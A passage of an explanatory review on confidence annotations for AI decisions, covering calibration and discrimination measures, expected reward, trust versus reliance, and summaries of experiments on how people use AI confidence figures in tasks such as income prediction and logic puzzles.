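# Confidence annotations on AI decisions: probabilities, detection scores and expected reward

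## What a confidence annotation says, and what calibrated trust means

A confidence annotation is an estimate, attached to a single decision by an AI system, of how likely that decision is to be right, to succeed or to pay off. Examples include the percentage beside a computer's diagnosis, the score on the box that a car's camera system draws around a pedestrian, and a chatbot's remark that it is "fairly sure". Developers add these annotations because AI systems make mistakes, and a system's average accuracy does not show which decisions are wrong. A doctor may know that a program reads 85% of scans correctly and still not know whether to believe its reading of the scan on the screen.

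Comparing stated probabilities with outcomes is older than machine learning. In *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, Lane (2025) cites an estimate that researchers have worked on it for three-quarters of a century, and counts 82 major measures of how well the probabilities match the outcomes. How people use the probabilities is a separate question, and even a perfectly accurate one can be useless to the person reading it.

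### What the annotation refers to

The most common confidence annotation is the probability that the program's answer is correct. A program that sorts cases into classes typically computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The largest of these becomes the program's confidence in its answer. When there are only two classes, readers can misinterpret the displayed figure, because it may be the probability of one fixed class rather than of the program's answer. For example, if a program puts a patient's chance of diabetes at 15% and therefore answers "no diabetes", its confidence in that answer is 85%.

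Detection confidence is more complicated, because an object detector outputs a class ("pedestrian"), a box with a position and a size, and a score. In *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection*, Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020) count a detection as right when the class is correct and the box overlaps the real object by more than a set amount, for example when the area they share is over half of the total area they cover. By this rule, 90 of 100 detections with a score of 0.9 should be right. The required overlap is a choice, and raising it makes some right detections wrong without changing their scores. The scores also don't cover objects the detector failed to find. A missed pedestrian has no box and therefore no score, and detections below the system's reporting threshold don't appear in the output either.

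For robots and software agents, the annotation is often the probability of completing a task, which means little without a definition of completion and a deadline. Expected reward, by contrast, is an amount in units the designer chooses. It is the average of an action's possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. It can be negative and has no natural maximum, so a user who reads "+4" needs to know the scale. Systems that learn by trial and error (reinforcement learning) often use a version called the Q-value, which is the total future reward an agent expects after a given action in a given state, usually with later rewards discounted.

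A language model's answer can also include a statement of confidence, as a number or in words. Words are harder to interpret because readers may take them to mean different probabilities, even when the event is clear. *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency* (Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues, 2021) describes a study of how the public read the reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Readers took "very likely" to mean about 60%, although the panel's guideline reserves the phrase for probabilities above 90%.

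A prediction set is a list of possible answers built to contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. That rate is the same for every case and describes the method over many lists, so it is not the probability that a particular list contains the right answer. The length of the list indicates how hard the case is, with one answer for an easy case and perhaps five for a hard one.

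### When two accurate annotations point in opposite directions

Suppose a robot can choose between two actions. Action A succeeds 90% of the time and earns 10 points when it does, but a failure costs 100 points. Action B succeeds only 60% of the time, also for 10 points, and a failure costs 5. Their expected rewards are:

A: 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = 9 − 10 = −1

B: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5) = 6 − 2 = +4

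A user who sees only the chances of success will pick A, while one who sees only the expected rewards will pick B and may wonder why the robot prefers an action that fails four times in ten. Both annotations are accurate, but only expected reward takes the size of the damage into account. Servajean and Servajean (2026) make the general point in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* that a slight chance of catastrophe can be reason enough to take the less certain option.

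Bhatt and colleagues give a medical example in which missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as a false alarm. To minimize expected harm, the program should report cancer whenever its probability exceeds 1 in 101. A patient with a 2% chance of cancer would therefore get a positive report, which is 98% likely to be wrong but is still the better report to give under that weighting. A doctor who saw "confidence: 2%" beside the report would probably disregard it.

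When stakes are high, small errors in the probabilities cause large errors in expected reward. For action A, each percentage point of success is worth 1.1 points of reward. If A's true success rate were 95%, its expected reward would be +4.5 and it would beat B. An error of five percentage points, which few people would notice, is therefore enough to reverse the ranking.

### Calibration and discrimination

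Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and frequency. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, 80 of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8 should be right. Write Ŷ for the system's answer, Y for the true one and P̂ for the stated confidence. Perfect calibration then means:

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1

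Calibration is a property of many decisions taken together. As Lane points out, a single decision is either right or wrong, so a confidence of 0.7 is off by 0.3 if the answer is right and by 0.7 if it is wrong. Someone who sees one 70% prediction fail learns almost nothing about whether 70% was the correct figure.

To measure calibration, researchers sort a system's decisions into groups (bins) of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its decisions that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE, which averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

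ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here n is the number of decisions, nₘ is the number in group m, accₘ is the share of that group that is right, and confₘ is its average confidence. For example, suppose a system gives 50 of 100 decisions a confidence of 90%, and 40 of those are right. That group has a gap of 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. If the system gives the other 50 a confidence of 60% and 30 of those are right, the second group has no gap. The ECE is then 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

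A low ECE can hide larger errors in some groups of decisions. The 0.05 in this example is an average over one group that is off by ten points and another that is exactly right, so a user who acts only on the 90% decisions faces the full ten-point error. ECE also depends on how decisions are grouped, and *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that the original definition leaves open how to draw the bins and how to treat problems with more than two classes. If 35 of the 60% decisions had been right instead of 30, the ECE would be 0.10 with two groups but zero with one wide group, because average confidence and accuracy would both be 75%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the same way when a bin mixes two kinds of patient. According to Lane, the most common form of calibration covers only the most likely class, which leaves the probability of a less likely but dangerous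 diagnosis unchecked.

Guo and colleagues found that the neural networks of their day were badly overconfident. On a standard set of images, a small five-layer network from the 1990s had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate but had an average confidence much higher than its accuracy. They also found a simple remedy, temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by a single number fitted on held-out data. Overconfidence is not universal among neural networks, though it came to be widely seen that way. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reported that some newer families of image classifiers were both highly accurate and well calibrated. Finding out whether a particular system is well calibrated therefore requires measuring it, preferably under the conditions in which people will use it.

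Perfect calibration is not enough to make an annotation useful. A system that is right 70% of the time and attaches "70%" to every decision has an ECE of zero, but its annotations give the user no way to tell cases where it is probably right from cases where it is probably wrong. The annotations lack discrimination, which is the degree to which confidence separates right decisions from wrong ones, whatever its absolute level. A common measure of discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

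Servajean and Servajean describe the reverse failure, an agent that gives 100% to every right answer and 99% to every wrong one. Its confidence separates the two perfectly, but any user who takes "99%" literally will be badly misled. Each of the three systems below is right in 70 cases out of 100.

| Annotations on 100 decisions | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on 50 decisions (40 right), 60% on 50 (30 right) | 0.05 | 0.62 |
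| 70% on every decision | 0 | 0.50 |
| 100% on the 70 right decisions, 99% on the 30 wrong ones | 0.30 | 1.00 |

Replacing "99%" with "0%" would make the system in the bottom row perfect. No relabelling can help the system above it, because that system gives every decision the same annotation. *Beyond Accuracy* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) draws the same contrast between calibration, which developers can often correct afterwards, and discrimination, which usually requires changes to the model or its training to improve.

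Li and Steyvers also tested how much discrimination helps people. They had 110 participants watch three-second animations of coloured dots and name the most common colour, then see an AI's answer with its confidence and revise their own if they wished. Participants were right 55% of the time on average without help. Four of the AIs had the same accuracy, 66%, and differed only in AUC. Participants ended at 67% when the AUC was 0.50, about what they would have got by copying the AI. They reached 69% at an AUC of 0.76, 73% at 0.89 and 78% at 0.99. A fifth AI was right only 55% of the time but had an AUC of 0.99, and its users also reached 78%.

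So a less accurate system can be more helpful if its confidence is informative. But the experiment's conditions favored the annotation, because participants saw the correct answer after each of 100 trials and could learn how far to trust the AI's numbers. A doctor who waits months for an outcome cannot learn this way. In Li and Steyvers's model, discrimination also adds nothing if the person is only guessing, because the best policy is then to follow the AI every time. Servajean and Servajean warn about comparing systems by AUC. A system that is better at the task has more information for judging its own answers, so a higher AUC may reflect a better classifier rather than any special ability to spot its own errors.

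### Trust, reliance and the difference between raising trust and calibrating it

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that draws on research into autopilots, ship navigation and industrial controllers, distinguishes trust from reliance. Trust is an attitude, a person's expectation that someone else or a machine will help them reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is behaviour: accepting the system's output, rejecting it, or handing over the decision. In this account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a controller but leave it off because there is no time to engage it. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also affect the choice. Researchers therefore can't predict behaviour well from a questionnaire about trust,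 or infer trust perfectly from a log of behaviour.

People can rely on automation too much or too little, and Lee and See give an example of each. When the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automated controllers and undermined their potential benefits. Lee and See call the first failure misuse and the second disuse. For AI advice, the corresponding terms are over-reliance (accepting wrong output) and under-reliance (rejecting correct output).

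Someone who follows well-calibrated 90% recommendations will be wrong one time in ten. Counting errors decision by decision classes each of those times as over-reliance, even though following the advice may have been sensible. Some over-reliance in this sense is unavoidable with any imperfect system. It is more useful to compare people's results with what a careful person could have achieved from the same information.

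Lee and See define calibrated trust as trust that matches what the system can do. Trust beyond that is overtrust, and trust short of it is distrust. They also require resolution, which means that trust varies with the system's reliability. If reliability ranges from 50% to 95% across situations while a user's trust barely moves, that trust may be about right on average but does little to guide decisions. A system's confidence, as measured above, can likewise be right on average and fail to tell cases apart. Their other requirement is specificity, which means that trust attaches to the particular function in use and follows changes from moment to moment. A confidence annotation is an attempt to support specific trust by estimating the system's reliability for every decision.

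Raising trust is therefore a different aim from calibrating it. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) illustrates the difference with an earlier study by Lai and Tan on detecting deception. The AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, close to chance. Showing people the AI's predictions, its accuracy or various explanations made them accept its advice more often and decide more accurately, but they accepted more of its wrong advice as well as its right advice. When a system is that much more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will improve their decisions, even if they have learned nothing about when it fails. If the system were less accurate than its users, the same increase in acceptance would do harm.

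### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

Most work on AI transparency has tried to explain why a model gave a certain answer. Bhatt and colleagues argue that a person can follow such an explanation and still be unable to judge whether the model is wrong or has too little information about the case. They propose uncertainty estimates as a complementary kind of transparency, and they divide the work into measuring, using and communicating uncertainty.

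Uncertainty is hard to measure because it has more than one source. Some comes from noise in the data, such as an unreliable clinical test, and data from more patients of the same kind will not remove it. Some comes from gaps in what the model has learned. A breast-cancer model trained mostly on older women may have learned little about younger ones, and more data on younger women would help. Softmax probabilities capture the noise but usually miss the gaps, so a model can assign a high probability to a prediction about a kind of patient that was rare in its training data. One way to expose this problem is to train several models separately and see where they disagree, which takes several times as much computation.

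People can use the estimate to weigh probabilities against consequences, as in the cancer example, or to hand difficult cases to a human. Bhatt and colleagues imagine a system that calls in a doctor whenever it estimates its chance of error at more than 5%. An underconfident system wastes the doctor's time on cases it had right, while an overconfident one acts alone on cases it should have handed over. Such uses depend on calibration at the threshold, which good average calibration over all cases does not guarantee.

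A well-calibrated annotation can still produce poorly calibrated trust, because people often misjudge probabilities. In a 2010 survey that Bhatt and colleagues cite, 20% of participants in Germany and the United States could not say which of 1%, 5% and 10% was the greatest risk. People also tend to underweight high probabilities and overweight low ones, and they find an 80% chance of survival more attractive than a 20% chance of death. An annotation can also put people off, as with the doctors Bhatt and colleagues describe, who see wide error bars on a cancer prediction and decide to override the model every time.

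Their case for transparency therefore depends on uncertainty being well calibrated and communicated effectively. They acknowledge that they are partly speculating about trust, and that researchers had barely studied how uncertainty estimates affect it. They say the aim should be appropriate trust rather than simply more of it.

Whether an annotation meets that aim must be checked separately for each system. The check should cover whether the annotation is accurate in both calibration and discrimination, whether people's reliance follows it, so that they accept more of the output when confidence is high and less when it is low, and whether their decisions improve. Meeting one of these criteria does not guarantee the next. People may ignore an accurate figure, or they may follow it and gain nothing because they cannot solve the cases in which the system is unsure either. As the deception study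 shows, their decisions can also improve while they remain unable to tell good advice from bad.

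## A calibrated percentage beside an income prediction

An accurate confidence figure can affect when people rely on an AI and still not improve their decisions. Zhang and colleagues found this in an experiment where people and an AI predicted strangers' incomes.

### The experiment

Zhang and colleagues recruited 72 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and showed them profiles of people from the 1994 US census. Participants had to predict whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each profile listed eight attributes, such as age, education and occupation. A number beside each attribute showed how many out of ten people with that attribute earned more than $50,000. For executives and managers, the number was 5. These numbers gave amateurs some of the knowledge that the AI had drawn from the same data, but each covered only one attribute,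 so participants had to combine the numbers themselves.

After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 more. In each case, they made their own prediction, saw some information about the AI, and then chose either their own prediction or the AI's as final. They learned the true answer after every case. They earned 5 cents for each correct final prediction and lost 2 cents for each wrong one.

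The confidence annotation was the AI's probability for the answer it predicted. Participants read that the prediction was "correct N times out of 10" for similar people. Zhang and colleagues checked these probabilities against the true incomes and found that the two matched very well.

The AI chose between two answers, so its confidence could range from 50% to 100%. Zhang and colleagues split this range into five equal bands and drew eight cases from each for every participant, to include enough cases in which the AI was unsure. As a result, the AI was right on only 75% of the cases in the experiment, compared with 84% of ordinary test cases. That 75% matches the average of the five bands' midpoints, as it should for a calibrated system.

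There were eight conditions with nine participants each, made by combining three choices:

- Participants either saw the AI's confidence or did not.
- They either saw its prediction or had to decide blindly whether to delegate the case. Zhang and colleagues considered blind delegation a stricter test of trust.
- The AI either used all eight attributes or lacked marital status, the most important one. Participants who worked with the reduced AI knew that they had information it did not, although its accuracy on ordinary cases was only a point lower, at 83%.

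### Reliance changed, but accuracy did not

Zhang and colleagues measured trust by how often participants switched to the AI's prediction after disagreeing with it. When participants could not see the prediction, the measure was how often they delegated the decision to the AI.

Participants who saw the AI's confidence switched more often when it was high, mainly above 80%, while those who did not see it switched at about the same rate whatever its level. Between 50% and 80% the display made little difference, although below 60% it seemed to make people switch slightly less. A test of whether the display's effect depended on the confidence level gave F(4,256) = 15.8, p < .001, which means that chance alone would very rarely produce so strong a pattern.

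This happened whether or not people could see the prediction, so a high figure led them to delegate even when they did not know what the AI would answer. The display also increased switching overall (F(1,64) = 4.64, p = .035), so it raised trust as well as calibrating it. Knowing that the AI lacked data on marital status made no detectable difference. Zhang and colleagues considered this rational, since the AI was about equally accurate with and without that data.

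Final accuracy did not detectably improve. Participants working alone were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the AI. Zhang and colleagues had expected people and the AI together to be more accurate than the AI alone on the low-confidence cases, but this did not happen.

### Why knowing when to doubt the AI was not enough

Zhang and colleagues think the reason is which cases people got wrong. When the AI's confidence was high, the display made participants switch to its prediction more often if they disagreed, but they usually agreed already.

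A low confidence score gave participants good reason to doubt the AI, but these cases were hard for people too. Participants were less accurate than the AI in all five confidence bands, although the gap was smaller where its confidence was low. If an AI is right 55% of the time on a group of cases, rejecting its answers only helps people who would be right more often than that.

Zhang and colleagues describe this in terms of error boundaries, the lines between the cases a person or machine tends to get right and those they tend to get wrong. In this task, people and the AI had largely the same boundaries. A confidence display should help more when the boundaries differ.

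Suppose an AI judges 100 cases. It gives 50 of them a confidence of 90% and is right on 45, and it gives the other 50 a confidence of 60% and is right on 30. Ann and Ben, working alone, are each right on 65 of the 100. Ann, like the AI, is less accurate on the 60% cases. Ben is good at those cases and poor at the 90% ones, perhaps because he knows a lot about unusual occupations and little about ordinary office jobs.

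| Right answers | AI at 90% (50 cases) | AI at 60% (50 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 45 | 30 | 75 |
| Ann alone | 40 | 25 | 65 |
| Ben alone | 25 | 40 | 65 |
| Ann, following the AI only at 90% | 45 | 25 | 70 |
| Ben, following the AI only at 90% | 45 | 40 | 85 |

If Ann follows the AI only when its confidence is high, she gets five fewer answers right than if she always follows it. Ben gets ten more right with the same policy. The AI, its confidence figures and the two people's overall accuracy are the same in both cases. Ann and Ben differ only in which predictions they get wrong on their own.

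More generally, let c be the AI's confidence, w(c) the share of cases with that confidence, and h(c) the person's own accuracy on those cases. If the AI is calibrated, the best accuracy that a person can reach by choosing at each confidence level whether to follow it is:

best accuracy = Σ w(c) × max(c, h(c))

This is higher than the AI's own accuracy only if h(c) is greater than c at some confidence level. Ben meets this condition because he is right on 80% of the cases where the AI's confidence is 60%. Zhang and colleagues' participants did not, on average, meet it in any of the five bands.

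Their explanation fits the results, but they did not test it directly. Their closest test was the condition in which people knew the marital status and the AI did not. Knowing the marital status gave people little advantage, because the AI did almost as well without it.

The experiment may also have been too small to detect a modest improvement. Only 36 people saw the AI's confidence and 36 did not, which makes 1,440 decisions in each group. Even if those decisions were independent, the margin of error on the difference between the groups would be about three percentage points. Any improvement would probably be modest. Calibrated confidence spread evenly between 50% and 100% has an AUC of about 0.72, and in Li and Steyvers's experiment, raising the AUC from 0.50 to 0.76 improved people's accuracy by just two points.

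### Comparing the AI's chances with the person's

The formula treats all cases with the same AI confidence alike. A person who is less accurate overall than the AI on cases where the AI is 60% confident may still be more accurate on some of them, and could gain by recognizing which. Recognizing them requires an estimate of the person's chance of being right as well as the AI's.

Ma, Lei and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should I Trust*, tried to estimate a participant's chance of being right on a new case, using the same kind of income task. They collected the participant's predictions on a small number of cases, fitted decision rules that imitated those predictions, and let the participant correct the rules. They then applied the rules to similar past cases with known incomes and used the share the rules got right as the estimate.

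In an experiment with 293 people, Ma and colleagues compared three uses of this estimate with showing the AI's confidence alone. The first displayed the estimate beside the AI's confidence, the second used both to adapt the workflow, and the third used both to adapt the recommendation. All three led to more appropriate trust, especially when the AI was wrong, and improved the joint decisions of people and AI. This supports Zhang and colleagues' argument, although the method requires a set of similar cases with known answers and a person whose decisions follow reasonably stable rules.

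Seeing an AI's confidence can change how confident people are in their own predictions. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone, 40 with an AI and 40 alone again. Their confidence in their own predictions moved toward the AI's, and the effect persisted after the AI was gone. The effect was weaker when they received immediate feedback on whether their decisions were correct. If people's confidence shifts while their ability stays the same, it becomes a worse guide to when they should overrule the AI.

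*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) proves that even a rational person may be unable to find the best policy from perfectly calibrated AI confidence and their own confidence. For example, suppose an AI gives a confidence of 70% to 200 cases and is right on 140 of them, so it is calibrated. The person feels sure about 100 of the cases, and the AI is right on 50 of those. The person feels unsure about the other 100, and the AI is right on 90 of those. The 70% is far from the AI's true accuracy in both groups.

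One remedy is to calibrate the AI's confidence separately for each level of the person's confidence. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (2025) reports that this adjustment made the AI's help more useful in a study of 703 people playing an online card game. Designers would therefore need data on a system's users as well as on the system itself.

### Explanations did not replace the percentage

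Many researchers had hoped that explaining a prediction would help people judge whether to believe it. Zhang and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with nine new participants. Instead of the confidence figure, these participants saw a bar chart of how much each attribute pushed the AI's prediction toward a higher or lower income. In principle the chart also shows uncertainty, because the prediction is uncertain when the bars in the two directions nearly cancel out.

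Participants did not use it that way. They switched at about the same rate at every confidence level, as did people who saw only the prediction. They switched no more often than that group (p = .66) and significantly less often than the group that saw the confidence figure (p < .001). Their final accuracy was no better.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people without training in machine learning may not think to add up the bars. They may just check whether the main reasons look sensible, and those reasons can look sensible even when the AI is close to guessing. In two of the low-confidence cases, the chart showed marital status as the main reason to predict a higher income, a plausible reason that would often appear in high-confidence cases too.

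This experiment had only 27 participants, nine per group, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested just one type of chart. A chart that showed the total of the bars might have worked better, but that total would itself be close to a confidence score.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a similar result from a more recent experiment. Participants saw an AI's answer and then an explanation of it. They were right 49.8% of the time after seeing the answer and 48.8% after the explanation, although their confidence rose. They had been told that the AI was right about 76% of the time, so they would have done much better by copying its answers.

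### A larger experiment found a small improvement

Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023), in *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, found that information about an AI's uncertainty improved people's decisions. In their experiment, 445 people predicted incomes from census profiles, credit risks from German loan records, or whether students would pass a course. One group worked without AI, another saw an AI's prediction, and a third saw the prediction with a picture of its uncertainty. Each participant judged 40 cases and learned the correct answer after each one.

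People were much more accurate when they saw the AI's prediction than when they worked alone (t(436) = 9.91). Adding the uncertainty improved accuracy a little more (t(436) = 2.36, p = .049). Because the groups were nearly equal in size, the ratio of the two t values suggests that this added gain was about a quarter of the gain from the prediction. People's confidence in their decisions also followed their accuracy most closely when they saw the uncertainty.

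Sample size may explain part of the difference from Zhang and colleagues' result. About 150 people saw the uncertainty and 150 saw only the prediction, roughly four times as many in total as the 72 in Zhang and colleagues' comparison. Even so, the result only just passed the usual threshold of p = .05. An effect of this size could easily have gone undetected in the smaller sample.

The improvement is also consistent with the argument about error boundaries, because only 2 of 150 participants beat the AI when they saw its predictions alone, and only 7 of 148 did when they also saw the uncertainty. Marusich and colleagues think this was because people and AI had the same information. Most of the gain could therefore have come from people overruling a more accurate system less often. Likewise, if Ann often rejects the AI's 90% answers, a display that leads her to accept them will raise her score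 toward 75. But to score above 75, she would need to be right on cases that the AI gets wrong and to know when to trust herself.

The quality of the uncertainty estimates may also explain the difference. Marusich and colleagues made 100 slightly altered copies of each profile, calculated the AI's probability for each copy, and used the true answers to check the results. They say the method is only suitable for experiments, because nobody knows the true answers in advance when a system is in use.

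Their check was weaker than it may seem. It used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 or 0). They found that scores below about 0.25 reliably identified the cases the AI got right. But with two possible answers, a single prediction's squared error is below 0.25 only when its probability is on the correct side of 50%. The check would therefore have succeeded almost regardless of whether cases marked 80% were right 80% of the time.

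In a second experiment, with 600 people, Marusich and colleagues compared ways of displaying the uncertainty. Some participants saw a single value and others a range, drawn either as a needle on a dial or as a plot of dots. Neither the added detail of a range nor the type of drawing made a detectable difference to accuracy, at least for decisions with two options.

### When people also know the system's overall accuracy

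In practice, people often see an overall accuracy figure as well as the confidence for each case. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, studied the combination with 1,224 people who predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. They varied three things:

- the AI's confidence, which was between 50% and 80% on every case for some participants and between 80% and 100% on every case for others;
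- its stated accuracy on earlier data, 60% or 90%;
- its observed accuracy on the first 20 cases, 55% or 95%, which participants learned only after finishing them.

All participants then judged the same 20 further cases with the same AI predictions, 80% of which were right.

Higher confidence made people believe the predictions more, but it had little effect on how often they switched to the AI's answers. Among participants whose AI was right on 55% of the first 20 cases, those who saw high confidence rated its predictions 7.2 percentage points more likely to be correct. In Rechkemmer and Yin's supplementary analysis of the same group, confidence explained about 11% of the variation in belief and only 0.5% of the variation in switching. On the last 20 cases, confidence had no detectable effect on switching, but observed accuracy had a large effect. People who had learned that the AI scored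 95% switched 0.75 standard deviations more often than people who had learned that it scored 55%.

This result need not conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that people follow confidence closely, because the two experiments measured different things. Each of Zhang and colleagues' participants saw confidence levels from 50% to 100%, so they could treat a 95% case differently from a 55% one. Each of Rechkemmer and Yin's participants saw only the low range or only the high one, and the analysis compared the groups' averages. It tested whether people trust a generally more confident AI more, not whether a person trusts the same AI more on the cases where its confidence is higher.

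Feedback may also have mattered. Zhang and colleagues' participants learned the answer after every case and could see that high-confidence predictions were more often right, whereas Rechkemmer and Yin's participants learned only a total after the first 20 cases. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people may regard accuracy as a fact and confidence as just an estimate. People can also change their beliefs without changing their decisions. Someone who already thinks the AI is probably right will accept its answer whether they put the chance at 65% or 72%.

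Some participants were right to pay little attention to the confidence scores, because their AI showed confidence above 80% on all of the first 20 cases but was right on only 55% of them. The observed accuracy was also an imperfect guide, since it came from only 20 cases. On the next 20, the AI's true accuracy was 80% for everyone, well above what half the participants had seen and well below what the other half had seen.

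### Adjusting the percentage to the way people read it

Even people who pay attention to a percentage may not give it its full weight. Prospect theory, a theory of how people choose between risks that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed, has a standard formula for the tendency to overweight low probabilities and underweight high ones. The perceived size of a probability p is:

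w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The number γ sets the strength of the distortion, and with γ = 1 there is none. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.71, an estimate for people in the United States. At that value a stated 90% feels like about 79%, and a stated 10% feels like about 17%.

Nizri and colleagues therefore proposed displaying a number that people will perceive as the correct one. Their approximate inverse of the formula turns a calibrated 80% into a displayed 94% and a calibrated 20% into 13%.

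They tested this with two tasks. In one, 150 people saw a forecast of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people acted as loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, saw an AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and could then revise their rating. Different groups saw the AI's original probabilities, calibrated ones, or either kind with the prospect theory correction. Another group saw corrected probabilities followed by random outcomes.

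Calibration reduced the expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loans, but the correlation between people's ratings and the AI's predictions hardly changed. This is not very surprising, because each participant saw only 20 cases, and an average error of nine percentage points amounts to fewer than two outcomes in 20. Correlation is also a poor way to detect the benefits of calibration. If all the probabilities were eight points too high, lowering them by eight points would make them more accurate without necessarily changing the correlation.

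Calibrated probabilities with the correction produced the highest correlation in both tasks. This correlation was statistically significantly higher than in every other version, except that in the loan task it did not differ significantly from the one for corrected but uncalibrated probabilities. Participants' reported trust in the AI did not differ significantly between versions, except that it was lower for the version with random outcomes.

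Nizri and colleagues interpret the higher correlation as a sign that people relied more on the AI, but a simpler explanation may be that the correction spreads the probabilities further from the middle. Random variation in people's ratings then matters less, so the correlation can rise even if people read every number literally. The group with random outcomes doesn't rule this out, because those participants could see that the forecasts were useless, which would lower the correlation whatever numbers were on the screen.

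Nizri and colleagues also did not compare how good people's decisions were under the different versions. A higher correlation with the AI's predictions helps only if following them more closely leads to better choices. The rain task had no correct choice to compare with, because the right moment to cancel depends on how much a person minds getting wet. The correction could even harm someone who takes percentages at face value, because they would read 94% and expect an error about one time in 17, when the true rate is one in five.

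## Misleading confidence scores, and whether users learn to correct them

The confidence figures in most of the income experiments were accurate or nearly so. Many AI systems display inaccurate figures, and language models in particular tend to be overconfident. If people follow misleading figures as readily as accurate ones, they will accept wrong answers shown with high confidence and reject right answers shown with low confidence. If they notice that the figures are consistently too high or too low, they may learn to adjust for the error.

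### Labels that contradict the answers

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants first answered each puzzle alone. They then saw a suggestion presented as an AI's, with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could change their answer. The researchers had written the suggestions themselves and made 10 of the 20 right, a better rate than the roughly 26% people had solved alone in a pilot study.

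On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues called calibrated, right suggestions were labelled high confidence and wrong ones low confidence. On seven others, which they called miscalibrated, the reverse was true. The remaining five suggestions had moderate confidence. Every participant saw all 20 puzzles, and nobody told them that some labels were misleading.

The AI's suggestions raised accuracy by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles (95% confidence interval 18 to 23) and by 2 points on the miscalibrated ones (0 to 4). A score for appropriate reliance was 0.47 on the calibrated puzzles and 0.25 on the miscalibrated ones. It counts cases in which people ended with the right answer despite wrong advice, or corrected their own mistake after right advice. When the person and the AI agreed from the start, a case counts only if the person's confidence then moved in the right direction.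 A score of 0.47 therefore does not mean that people relied on the AI badly more than half the time, because someone who was right, saw the AI agree and stayed just as confident adds nothing to the score.

Low confidence in right answers seems to have reduced people's accuracy more than high confidence in wrong ones. Fregosi and colleagues calculated an odds ratio for each kind of mistake, where a value above 1 means the harmful response was more common than the helpful one. For people who had the right answer and then saw wrong advice, the ratio was 0.14 when the advice came with low confidence and 0.46 when it came with high confidence, so more people kept their right answer than gave it up in both cases. For people who had a wrong answer and then saw right advice, the ratio was 0.54 when the advice came with high confidence and 6.29 when it came with low confidence, so most people in the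 low-confidence case rejected the right answer. This had a large effect on accuracy because the puzzles were hard. If 26% of people can solve a puzzle alone, wrong advice can lower accuracy by at most 26 percentage points, while right advice can raise it by up to 74.

Fregosi and colleagues used "calibrated" in a much stricter sense than agreement between confidence and the frequency of correct answers. Suppose that "highly confident" means an 80% chance of being right. A calibrated system will then be wrong on two of every ten answers with that label, but Fregosi and colleagues would count those two as miscalibrated. The labels in their eight calibrated puzzles perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and the labels in their seven miscalibrated puzzles were reversed. The 18-point difference is therefore between the best possible labels and the worst possible ones. A real system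 whose percentages are somewhat too high would fall in between.

Participants rated the advice as slightly more useful on the calibrated puzzles (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale, p = .002). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when a label did not fit, but a simpler explanation is that people followed the labels. They rated highly confident advice 2.48 on average and slightly confident advice 1.87, so a few more "high" labels among the calibrated puzzles could produce the whole difference.

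The two groups also contained different puzzles, and everyone saw them in the same order. The narrow confidence intervals describe variation among 184 people and give little information about variation among 15 puzzles. If the right answers were easier to recognize in the calibrated group, part of the 18 points would be unrelated to confidence.

### A ten-point error that most people missed

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a milder error. They asked 126 people whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants chose a city, saw an AI's choice with a confidence percentage, and then made a final choice. The AI was right on 70% of the photos for all three groups of 42 people, but its confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Each score was within 15 points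 of the group's average.

In this experiment, "well calibrated" meant only that average confidence equalled overall accuracy. This is a looser condition than requiring the two to match at every confidence level, and far looser than the one Fregosi and colleagues used.

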